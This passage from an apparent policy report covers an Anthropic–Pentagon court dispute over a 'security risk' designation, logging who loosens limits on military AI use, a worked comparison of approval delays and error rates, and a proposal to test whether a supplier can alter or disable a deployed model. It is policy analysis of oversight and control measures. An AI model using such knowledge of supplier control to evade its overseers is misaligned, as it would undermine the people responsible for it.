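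The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably grant it.

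Neither court decided whether suppliers should limit military uses of AI. The California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, and the appeals court did not forbid companies to offer products with limits on their use. A rehearing would mainly settle what the government may do to a company whose terms it rejects.

### Records of every change

The dispute over who may loosen a limit is partly about facts that armies could collect. Each time somebody changed a limit, they could record who asked for the change, what evidence that person had, how long the decision took and what happened afterwards. They would also have to record checks that staff skipped or shortened, since Minab suggests that these may matter more than formal requests.

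Exercises could then compare two arrangements on the same scenarios. Suppose a local commander restores a limit within four minutes and is wrong 10% of the time, while a higher headquarters takes forty minutes and is wrong 8% of the time. The extra 36 minutes would improve safety very little. If the headquarters were wrong only 1% of the time, the delay would usually be justified for attacks on trucks, though perhaps not when troops are under fire.

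The most useful step for understanding the recent wars would be to publish the Pentagon's inquiry into Minab and the Israeli orders of October 2023, with names and sources removed. These would show who approved each change and what the approvers had been told about the errors. To test a supplier's control over a deployed model, independent engineers could try to alter or disable it using only the access the supplier has. If they failed, the main remaining risk would come from the next version, and the Pentagon could decide when to install it.
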